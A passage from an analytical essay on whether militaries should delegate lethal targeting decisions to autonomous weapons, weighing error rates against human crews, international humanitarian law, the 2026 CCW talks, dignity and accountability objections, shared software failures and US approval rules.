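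An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion about overall safety, though with a smaller gap. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymos and 4.06 for human drivers.

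To calculate this, the researchers first had to decide what counted as a crash. Federal rules required driverless-car companies to report even a scrape on the way into a car park, which a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22% of the 736 incidents from all companies and under a fifth of those involving driverless Waymos. Counting every Waymo incident would have given a rate of about seven per million miles and made the taxis look worse than human drivers. Any comparison between a closely monitored weapon and soldiers who report their own mistakes needs a similar correction.

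The average also hid large differences between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few miles.

Waymo compares its software with all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. It has also compared the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A military would have the same trouble calculating a combat error rate for rested crews, unless it recorded how long every crew had been awake.

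Most driverless-car companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares types of crash instead of crash rates, and finds that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. If a military kept its number of engagements secret, a similar method could still show whether a weapon's mistakes involved friendly forces more often than human mistakes did, but not which had the higher error rate.

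In Jang's study, a language model sorted the crashes by reading descriptions that the companies had written. According to the contact areas recorded in the official data, the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Investigators who rely on a unit's own account of a strike could be misled in the same way.

### Where war differs from traffic

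A weapon's low error rate in the first month of a war may be a poor guide for a commander in the third, because an enemy, unlike the drivers around a Waymo, is trying to make the weapon fail. An enemy who learns that it ignores ambulances can put a red cross on an ammunition lorry, and one who learns what it mistakes for a tank can park decoys beside a school. Human crews face deception too, but they may notice it and adapt before anyone has updated the software.

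Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every new version of a car's software, and every change in where the car drives, may invalidate the earlier evidence. Similarly, a weapon that receives a new target library each week might never complete 61,500 trials with the same software. Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their systems look good.

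A car can also usually reduce the danger by slowing down or stopping. A weapon that holds fire may let a missile through, so its testers also need to measure how often it wrongly holds fire, an error rate that road-safety researchers can mostly do without. There is also no equivalent of an odometer for lethal decisions. Militaries record the shots they fire much more carefully than the occasions when someone looked at a person through a sight and decided not to shoot.

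Even Waymo has driven too few miles to find a statistically significant difference between its cars' death rate and that of human drivers, so it does not compare deaths separately. Its total is now close, though, to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. No military is likely to accumulate a record of that size for decisions to kill.

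For air defence, though, a military could collect some of this evidence in peacetime. It could connect the software to a working radar, disconnect the launchers, and count how often the software classified a passing aircraft as a missile. A radar that covered 1,000 flights a day would reach 61,500 in about two months. Ten radars in different places could reach the 1.35 million for the stricter standard in about four and a half months, if none produced a false classification and the software stayed the same. But those flights would include no enemy missiles, so testers would still have to stage attacks to find out how many threats the software and the crews would miss.

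## Legal and moral limits on the comparison

Many lawyers and philosophers would not let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer threats than trained crews tested under the same conditions. Some doubt that any test could cover what the law requires. Others would object even if the machine never made a mistake.

### Duties instead of a permitted error rate

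International humanitarian law sets duties for the people who plan and order each attack, rather than a percentage of attacks that may go wrong. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds countries that never joined the treaty. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, whatever happened afterwards.

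An error rate measures only results, so a lower rate does not show that a commander acted lawfully. Suppose one commander checks every target as carefully as time allows, and four of 100 strikes still hit civilians by mistake. Another skips the checks and, by luck, hits civilians in only two of 100 strikes. Only the second commander broke the law, despite having the lower error rate.

Error rates still matter legally because they are evidence of what a commander could reasonably believe. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes ambulances for army lorries in heavy rain can't reasonably send it to a district with a hospital during a storm. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes international humanitarian law, describes draft international rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The rules would require states to test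 these weapons in realistic and varied conditions and make sure that the weapons identify and engage targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. This standard doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

An average can also hide a failure that the law never allows. Attacking someone who is surrendering is illegal, and a soldier who does it deliberately commits a war crime. But few of the fighters a weapon encounters will be trying to surrender. If one in 1,000 is, a weapon that shoots everyone who surrenders but makes no other errors will be right 99.9% of the time.

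Timing raises another difficulty. Suppose an operator sends a drone into a valley to destroy artillery trucks, and it finds one two hours later. At launch, there was no particular truck to verify. Sari reads the ICRC's position as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch. He argues that this is impossible because the duty applies to the actual object attacked and continues until somebody or something has identified it. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and picking out the individual object. The operator can decide in advance that enemy artillery trucks are lawful targets, but the drone has to pick out the individual truck.

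Judging proportionality depends on verifying the target, since nobody can judge the likely civilian harm from destroying a truck without knowing which truck it is. The operator can reduce this problem by choosing a valley with no civilians and a short search time.

### Matching a reasonable commander, or beating one

Heller says that even most critics who worry about consequences accept his standard that machines should do at least as well as human soldiers. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, two of the critics he cites, describe the usual test as doing at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier". Most soldiers in a badly trained army might not meet that standard.

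The existing duty to do what is feasible can already require more of a machine than of a soldier, because what is feasible depends on the equipment. A soldier who meets an armed stranger in a doorway may have two seconds to decide, while a drone might be able to circle for an hour without risking anyone's life. If the drone only had to match the soldier, it could also fire after two seconds. The existing duty rules this out when its operator can feasibly watch for an hour. No separate rule for machines is necessary, provided that nobody uses the soldier's haste as an excuse for the drone.

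Heller goes further and argues that if autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties, a state that had them would be legally obliged to use them, because Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN and became a leading critic of these weapons, accepted that such an obligation could exist. Militaries have generally rejected the similar argument that if they own guided bombs, they must use them in every attack. Heller's argument is weaker for a whole war than for a particular attack that either a human or a machine could carry out and in which the machine is clearly safer for civilians.

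A different test is whether a reasonable commander would use this machine against these targets in this place. This test applies to the commander's judgment rather than the machine's. IHL places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as some states pointed out in Reuters' report for ThePrint, so a machine can't be a reasonable commander, however well it scores. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, says that the reasonable commander test still applies under the different policies of the United States, Britain and NATO.

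This last test fits the existing law best, because a person keeps the duty. The comparison with humans still matters, since a commander who had a more accurate crew available would need a good reason to send the machine. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) found that states disagree about how to apply parts of IHL to autonomous weapons, although they agree that it applies.

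### "Human control" and the UN decision

States have been debating autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) said that autonomous weapons may be used only in accordance with international humanitarian law (IHL), and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

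In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's law-of-war centre. American delegates argue that international humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters and that people remain accountable throughout. They also say a fixed standard would hold back forces whose enemies ignore it. A gun defending a ship against drones may need less human input during an attack than a drone searching for targets in a city.

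That example is persuasive, but it doesn't count against the draft, because "context-appropriate" control could also differ between the ship and the city. The disagreement is over the word "control". Good faith and care describe how a commander decides to use a weapon, while control also covers what the commander can do afterwards, such as limiting where the weapon goes or calling it back. An excellent test record might be most of what a commander needed to justify sending the weapon under the American wording, but under the draft's wording it would not be enough if nobody could limit what the weapon did next.

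Varella (2026), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for a women's peace organisation that favours a ban, reports that many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak to protect civilians. Pakistan's delegates answered the complaint that "control" does not appear in existing IHL by saying that states should judge the safeguards by whether they meet present dangers, not by whether the words are old. By the end of that week, more than 70 states wanted to begin negotiations based on the draft. The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to American flexibility but warns that "appropriate" judgment can become a formality in a long war with a very large number of targets.

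On 21 November 2026, the CCW's 128 member states agreed to the "elaboration of an international instrument", wording they chose because some had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

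The ICRC wants the rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts' draft of July 2026 did not do. The ICRC's main reason, which is partly about performance, is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Good enough test results could in principle change that view. They would not address its other concerns, that police forces might adopt the weapons and that criminals or armed groups might obtain them, and better performance at finding people would make the weapons more dangerous when misused.

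The ICRC would let machines attack objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops and stops being one after they get off, so a machine could identify the bus correctly and still destroy it after the troops have left. Tanks are a safer category because they remain military objects.

### Dignity and respect

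Heyns also objected to delegating the decision to use force even to a machine that is more accurate than a person. In a passage that Heller quotes, he wrote that a machine without morality or mortality "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision". He thought a human being should decide afresh each time, because otherwise the victim becomes an object that a process has sorted for destruction.

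Courts raise a similar worry. Even if software convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, some defendants would feel wronged that nobody who understood what prison means had considered their case. Unlike defendants, enemy soldiers get no hearing, and an attacker may legally kill them in their sleep. But Heyns could reply that this makes it more important for the attacker, at least, to understand what killing them means.

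Heller first argues that the machine decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and so a person has decided to kill. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a robot with a will of its own, but a weaker one to Heyns, because the person has chosen a category of target and may never consider the particular man who dies.

Heller answers that point in a second reply. If killing people as members of a category violates human dignity, so does much of modern war, because militaries have long used weapons and tactics that don't identify individual people. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. In "signature strikes", American drone crews have killed groups of men because their behaviour matched a pattern, without knowing who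 they were.

The torpedo is a poor comparison, since a submarine is a military object and its crew are all lawful targets. The signature strikes are a closer comparison, but someone who shares Heyns's view can accept it and conclude that those strikes are wrong too. Heller shows that critics who object only to autonomous weapons are inconsistent, but they could become consistent by objecting to other weapons as well.

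Some critics of autonomous weapons say that killing is acceptable only if the killer can be troubled by it, or only if the killer also risks death. Heller answers the first group that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and that one drone pilot compared killing people to squashing ants. He answers the second that bomber crews and snipers fight in ways meant to keep them safe. He also doubts that victims care whether a person or a program aimed the weapon, since someone under a falling shell can't know, and might prefer an accurate machine to a soldier with a bayonet.

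The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a more moderate case. He argues that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves to the extent that they violate the respect owed to an enemy's humanity. But he accepts that this respect might exist between the officer who releases the weapon and the people the officer means to kill. He also grants that killing fewer non-combatants would make "a strong consequentialist case" for using the weapons, in a sentence Heller quotes.

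Whether error rates matter therefore depends on whether the dignity objection is absolute or can be outweighed. Amoroso and his co-authors treat it as absolute, so no improvement in the technology can override it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also think it matters that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but they allow that this objection might be outweighed if autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. Anyone who agrees with them needs the error rates, because the objection might outweigh ten extra deaths but not 9,000. Heller concedes that he cannot refute the absolute view, whose premises people either accept or reject. But those who accept it should say plainly that they would let more civilians die so that a human being makes the decision.

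### Rage and mercy

A machine can't act out of revenge or pity. Heyns thought that decisions over life and death may require compassion, which people at least might have. Heller replies that compassion is irrelevant to complying with international humanitarian law, that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion itself can have bad results. For example, a soldier might take pity on an enemy scout who then directs artillery onto a village.

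The first answer is right about the law but exposes a limit of the comparison. A soldier who sees a sleeping enemy and leaves him alone has spared someone he could lawfully have killed. A tester would either ignore this or record it as a missed threat, so the results never count mercy as a success for the human side.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, challenge the assumption that killing without emotion is an improvement. They argue that systematic killing has long depended on detachment, and that autonomous weapons encourage a military to treat the people it targets as worth less. They also think the weapons weaken the moral agency of those who kill, who get used to managing a process instead of making a choice.

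These arguments mostly concern different failures. Heller's evidence is about soldiers who lose control in a fight, while Renic and Schwarz worry about an organisation that is fully in control. The massacre at My Lai in 1968 supports both sides. American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the survivors and got them out. Machines that obeyed the laws of war would not have killed any of the villagers, but machines set to treat everyone in the village as an enemy would have killed them all, and none would have intervened as Thompson did.

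Which danger is greater depends on who controls the weapons. Removing angry soldiers from the decision probably saves lives when commanders want to obey the law. But soldiers who might refuse are one of the few obstacles to a government planning an atrocity, even though many soldiers in history have not refused. A test conducted with lawful orders can't measure the danger of losing that obstacle.

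### Who answers for an error

Critics often say that delegation leaves an accountability gap, because nobody can put a machine on trial. Testing this claim requires comparing what happens after a machine's error with what happens after a person kills the wrong people.

| What happened | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|
| A soldier deliberately murders a civilian | The soldier, for a war crime. A commander who should have prevented or punished it. The state. |
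| A soldier honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter | Usually nobody, for a war crime. The soldier or a superior may face discipline for carelessness. The state may owe an explanation or compensation. |
| An autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter | Whoever used it, if they meant it to kill civilians or knew that it would. Users, testers or officials may face discipline for carelessness. The state, as before. |

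A machine's error looks much more like a soldier's honest mistake than like murder, and courts rarely punish soldiers for honest mistakes. No one went to prison for the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner. If the gap in criminal responsibility means that civilians die and nobody is guilty of a crime, it already exists with human soldiers. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit murder is as guilty as a murderer with a rifle. This supports Heller, who thinks critics greatly overstate the gap and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons.

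A better version of the criticism is that an autonomous weapon's error may not be traceable to one person's mistake. When a soldier shoots the wrong man, the mistake is his, and an investigator can ask him why he made it. With an autonomous weapon, a programmer wrote a general rule, a tester found the average error rate acceptable, and a commander relied on the tester. Each may have behaved reasonably given what they knew, even though together they knew enough to prevent the death. Something similar happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. Tests had shown that its software misclassified objects, but an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer at a control post.

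Putting a human back in the decision does not necessarily help. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target proposed by an ally's AI, which the commander did not build and cannot fully check. The commander is clearly responsible in a formal sense. But holding someone responsible for an error they had no real chance of catching gives the public someone to blame and does little to prevent another error.

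Testing a weapon makes it harder for a commander to plead ignorance of its errors. Before a test, a commander might honestly be surprised that the weapon mistakes farm lorries for missile launchers. Once a test has shown this, using the weapon among farms starts to look reckless. International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and that uncertainty applies to human errors too. A military could narrow the gap in accountability by making one named person approve each weapon for stated conditions, giving that person the full test results, and requiring an investigation whenever the weapon hits the wrong target.

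### A lower total with worse errors for some

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) gives algorithmic bias as one reason to ban systems that target people. The concern is that a machine can make fewer errors than humans overall and still be more dangerous to a group it misidentifies, perhaps because its training data included few members of that group.

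Suppose soldiers guarding a road encounter 100,000 harmless people in a year, 90,000 of them townspeople and 10,000 herders who carry long staffs. The soldiers wrongly shoot 0.1% of each group. A machine would shoot only 0.02% of the townspeople but 0.4% of the herders, because it often mistakes a staff for a rifle.

| Group | Wrongly shot by soldiers | Wrongly shot by the machine |
|---|---|---|
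| 90,000 townspeople | 90 | 18 |
| 10,000 herders | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 58 |

The machine spares 42 people overall but makes each herder four times as likely to be shot. Someone who cares only about the total would use the machine. The herders could fairly object that they are being killed to make the road safer for others, and that nobody asked for their consent.

The police experiments that Heller cites suggest that soldiers have biases too, so unequal errors are not automatically a reason to prefer people. In this case, if the military can use the machine near the town and soldiers where the herders cross, the total falls to 28 and neither group is worse off than before. It would find that solution only if it reported the errors for each group separately. Once the military knows about the staffs, its duty to take feasible precautions would also make it hard to justify using the machine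 among herders.

### What better performance would settle

The objections differ in what would answer them.

| Objection | Would fewer errors answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine can't tell civilians from fighters, or recognise surrender | Yes, if the tests include enough of the hard cases |
| It is more dangerous to one group | Yes, if its errors fall for that group and not just on average |
| Nobody can predict where it will fail | Partly. Rare failures may still be unpredictable |
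| A person must make the legal judgments | No. This depends on how states interpret or change the law |
| Nobody answers for its errors | No, though there would be fewer errors to answer for |
| Being killed by a machine violates dignity | Not if dignity is a veto. Possibly if it is a weight |
| It can't show mercy or refuse an atrocity | No. It may carry out an unlawful order more efficiently |
| Police, criminals or armed groups may misuse it | No. Better performance may make this worse |

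Autonomous weapons could also make wars more frequent, and this objection grows stronger as the weapons improve. Voters have less reason to oppose a war if few of their country's soldiers will die in it. Heller considers this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it, because weapons that also killed fewer civilians would remove another reason for restraint. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. A machine that halved the civilian deaths in each war would save no civilians if it led governments to fight twice as many wars of the same size.

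## Deciding whether to delegate, and when to withdraw

A military that still wants to delegate a lethal decision after weighing these objections should do so only if the machine passes two tests. The first sets an absolute minimum. Using the machine must be lawful, and people must be able to predict what it will do within stated conditions and be able to stop it. The second compares the harm the military expects from the machine with the harm it expects from the best feasible alternative, which may be a human crew or a crew with a decision aid.

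### Why one test is not enough

Suppose drones that loiter over a front line for 12 hours hit fewer civilian lorries than the present pilots do, but nobody can recall them after launch. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire starting at noon, a drone launched at 10 a.m. will keep destroying enemy lorries until 10 p.m. Even if it identifies every lorry correctly, every attack after noon breaks the ceasefire, so the drones fail the minimum requirement for delegation despite their lower error rate.

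Suppose a new radio link lets operators recall the drones, so the drones now meet the floor. They might still hit twice as many civilian lorries as rested pilots would with the same cameras. A military that applied only the floor would buy the drones without learning about this difference.

Predictability is the hardest part of the floor to define. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, and that even a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. That is a reason to require more predictability where there are more people or objects the weapon could hit by mistake. A drone might meet the requirement over a desert in daylight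 but not over a town at night, in which case the military could use it only over the desert.

Blanchard and colleagues also want regulators to consider how good the evidence behind an estimate is. Two machines may both have a measured error rate of 0.2%, though one was tested in many kinds of terrain and weather and the other only on a single range in summer. Regulators should treat them differently, since the second estimate may be worthless in winter.

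Operators can't recall some missiles after launch, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop. Such weapons need limits in place before launch, such as a fixed area, a few hours of fuel or a small number of shots. The floor can then specify the most damage the weapon could do before somebody stops it or it runs out of fuel.

A minimum standard of predictability could rule out a machine that would have killed fewer civilians on average than the people it replaced. But that average comes from past conditions, and if nobody knows what makes the machine fail, nobody can tell whether next month's conditions will be similar. The expected reduction in civilian deaths is then much less certain than it looks.

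### From an error rate to total harm

The comparison should cover total harm as well as error rates. In a hypothetical case, humans wrongly engage four in every 1,000 protected objects they assess, meaning people, vehicles and buildings that the force should not attack. A machine wrongly engages two in every 1,000. If humans assess 1,000 such objects during a campaign, they will wrongly engage four on average. If the machine is so fast and cheap that the force uses it to assess 10,000, it will wrongly engage 20 on average, which is five times as many despite its error rate being half as high.

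The break-even volume is the number of assessments at which the machine is expected to do as much harm as the people it replaces. If people with an error rate *h* would have assessed *N* objects, and the machine's error rate is *m*, the break-even volume is *N* × *h* ÷ *m*. Here the machine errs half as often as people do, so the break-even volume is 1,000 × 4 ÷ 2, or 2,000 objects. Beyond that, the machine is expected to cause more wrongful engagements than the people would have.

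A shared failure is one fault that makes many copies of the machine err in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that such a failure causes another 500 wrongful engagements during the campaign, the machine's expected total rises by 0.01 × 500, or five, to 25. The new break-even volume depends on whether the damage from a shared failure grows with use.

| Shared failure | Machine's expected total at 10,000 assessments | Break-even volume |
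|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1% chance of wrongly engaging an extra 5% of all objects assessed | 25 | 1,600 |
| 1% chance of 500 extra wrongful engagements, however little the force uses the machine | 25 | None |

In the last row, the shared failure alone adds five expected wrongful engagements, more than the four that people would have caused in total. At 1,000 assessments, the machine's lower error rate prevents two wrongful engagements, so the chance of the shared failure would have to be below 0.4% for the machine to cause fewer expected wrongful engagements than people.

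All this assumes that the force makes the extra 9,000 assessments only because it has the machine. If it would have made all 10,000 anyway, people would have wrongly engaged 40 objects, so the machine's 25 would be an improvement. Manufacturers will tend to assume that the work has to be done anyway, while critics will tend to assume that the machine creates it. Commanders can check by asking how many assessments their crews made in earlier campaigns and why they didn't make more.

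The extra assessments may also do some good. Twenty-one more wrongful engagements may be justified if the assessments expose rocket launchers that would have killed hundreds of people, but they are much harder to justify if the assessments mostly add low-ranking fighters to a target list.

The expected total of 25 is also an average of very different outcomes. In 99 campaigns out of 100 the machine would wrongly engage about 20 objects, and in the other about 520. A government might reasonably prefer a steady 30 to that risk if 520 mistakes could bring a neighbouring country into the war.

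### Scharre on copies that fail together

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, made the best-known argument about shared failures in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He compares an autonomous weapon with the same weapon when a person approves each engagement, and assumes that both work properly in most conditions. His argument is about how much damage a weapon can do between starting to fail and being corrected, so it doesn't depend on the autonomous weapon making mistakes more often.

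Suppose a faulty launcher fires at a friendly aircraft every ten seconds, and its operators need 40 seconds to notice and switch it off. It would fire about four missiles, and ten launchers with the same fault in the same conditions would fire about 40. A crew that had to approve every shot might approve the first, but it could see the result before approving the next. Scharre calls a person in this role a fail-safe, someone who may not prevent the failure but can limit it.

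Identical software has already failed on several aircraft at once, though no weapon fired. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computer systems of all eight shut down. The date line was well known, but testers had not discovered how crossing it would affect the software.

Testing cannot find every such fault. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing has cut errors in some software to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. He says the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which would contain about 2,000 errors at the lower rate. Most may be harmless, but nobody can test every combination in which they might matter. An enemy will also look for them, and a trick that works on one copy of the software will probably work on the rest.

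If each of 100 drones has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one will fail per day, and ten or more will fail together less than once in a million days. If a single shared fault has a 1% chance of disabling them all, the average is still one per day, but all 100 will fail together on about one day in 100. A few weeks of trials could easily miss such a day.

The human fail-safe is weaker when decisions must be made quickly. Scharre himself says that letting a driver grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at motorway speed gives only "the illusion of control". An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds may not learn that the first strike was a mistake until long after approving the twentieth.

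### When people make the same mistake

People also share errors, which weakens the contrast with machines. That contrast depends on human errors varying, so that when one gunner fires at a friendly vehicle, the next may hesitate. But the Army taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same software. The order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy applied to every American ship in the area, and a false report at Nasiriyah led to at least eight attacks on the same Marines. Outdated intelligence, the most likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab, can mislead any number of crews at once.

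A fair comparison has to include people's shared failures too. If the people in the invented example have a 1% chance of a shared failure that causes 100 extra wrongful engagements, perhaps because of a bad order, their expected total of wrongful engagements rises from four to five. If the machine's shared failures grow with its use, including this human failure raises the machine's break-even volume from 1,600 to 2,000, the same as if neither side had shared failures.

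People who share a false belief still have more chances to notice it than machines do. The captain of the Sides judged the airliner harmless, and the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes. Identical programs given the same information will usually reach the same answer, and an autonomous weapon will stop for an unexpected sight only if its developers have prepared it to.

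Software has an advantage over soldiers once a fault is found, because a developer can correct every copy within days. Orders to protect Afghan civilians in 2007 and 2008, by contrast, failed to stop the worst incidents. But a faulty update can spread just as quickly as a correction. A military can limit that danger by installing each update on a tenth of its weapons first, or by keeping two programs from different developers in service. Programs trained on the same images may still fail on the same objects, so the military would have to test for this.

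Scharre's argument is strongest against large numbers of identical weapons that act faster than anyone can check. It is much weaker against a single interceptor battery with eight missiles, because the battery can launch at most eight of them by mistake.

### What approval rules ask for

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They must verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon off.

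These requirements resemble the absolute floor, but the directive includes no error rate. It aims to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but doesn't specify them. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how often people err at the same task, so a weapon could pass both reviews without a human baseline.

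The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also doesn't cover every wrongful one. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and excessive collateral damage. If a commander told a drone to destroy every lorry on a road used by farmers, its attacks on the farmers would be wrongful, though arguably not unintended.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only objects, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriot's shootdowns in 2003 are among the best-documented errors of any such weapon. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military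 need.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), no weapon had been required to go through senior review as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons they had reviewed since then.

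On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies with such a "compressed" rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public.

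The memorandum says that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is an absolute standard. It also orders officials to develop standard testing methods, which would be a natural place to require a human baseline.

A stricter framework is before Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the existing reviews into law. The bill would also require means of stopping a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a central repository of failures and near misses. But the same draft would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding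 for the office that is supposed to oversee the testing. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

A repository of failures would be useful, but calculating an error rate also takes the number of decisions in which a failure could have occurred. The required targeting records could supply that number if they included the objects the weapon assessed but did not attack.

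As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must determine under Article 36 whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate and does not require a comparison between the weapon's error rate and that of soldiers. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A British principle from civilian safety law comes closer to a comparative test. It requires companies in dangerous industries to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Blanchard and colleagues explain that it classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. If a military applied this principle to weapons, a machine that made half as many errors as human crews could still fail the test if adding a cheap second camera would halve its errors again.

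### Options short of full delegation

A machine that outperforms the present crews may still be a worse choice than a cheaper or safer arrangement, so the military should compare it with at least four alternatives.

The military could improve the crews. If rest and practice cut the hypothetical crews' error rate from four to 2.5 in 1,000, the machine's break-even volume, ignoring shared failures, would drop from 2,000 to 1,250. This wouldn't work for every task, because even a well-rested person can't track 50 incoming drones. The military should also set a deadline for the improvement, so that repeated delays don't block a machine that would save lives now.

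It could give the crews a decision aid. Scharre prefers teams of people and machines wherever possible, because they combine a machine's speed with a person's ability to adapt. But an aid can also increase the number of targets approved. If an officer approves 80 targets an hour instead of 30, the share of approvals that are wrong has to fall by five-eighths to keep the number of wrong approvals per hour the same.

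The machine could have only a veto. A soldier would decide to fire, and the software would block the shot if it recognised a civilian, a friendly vehicle or a hospital. This reduces the danger of automation bias, because the soldier decides before the machine gives an answer. A fault shared by many weapons would also make them hold fire instead of attacking. Suppose the software blocked three of the crews' four wrongful engagements, but also 5% of their correct ones. Crews that would have stopped 100 attackers would then stop 95. That loss might be acceptable at a checkpoint but disastrous on a ship under missile attack. An override would help in an emergency, if the system recorded each use and someone reviewed it later. Otherwise soldiers might start dismissing the block as routinely as officials reportedly dismissed the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

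Finally, it could delegate within narrow limits. The machine might be allowed to attack only tanks, in one valley, for six hours. Such limits keep the machine away from most protected objects. Limiting ammunition also restricts the damage from a shared failure. If all the machines in the invented example carried 100 shots between them, the worst failure could cause at most 100 wrongful engagements instead of 500. A 1% chance of that failure would add one wrongful engagement to the expected total instead of five. The machines would then have a break-even volume of 1,500, where before they had none.

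Brennan Deveraux, a researcher at the US Army War College, favours this kind of control in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026). He argues that people have focused too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and that human judgment lies mostly in the earlier choices of where, when and against what to use it. He would train and certify the planners, restrict the types of target and situation, and have units complete a checklist for each mission.

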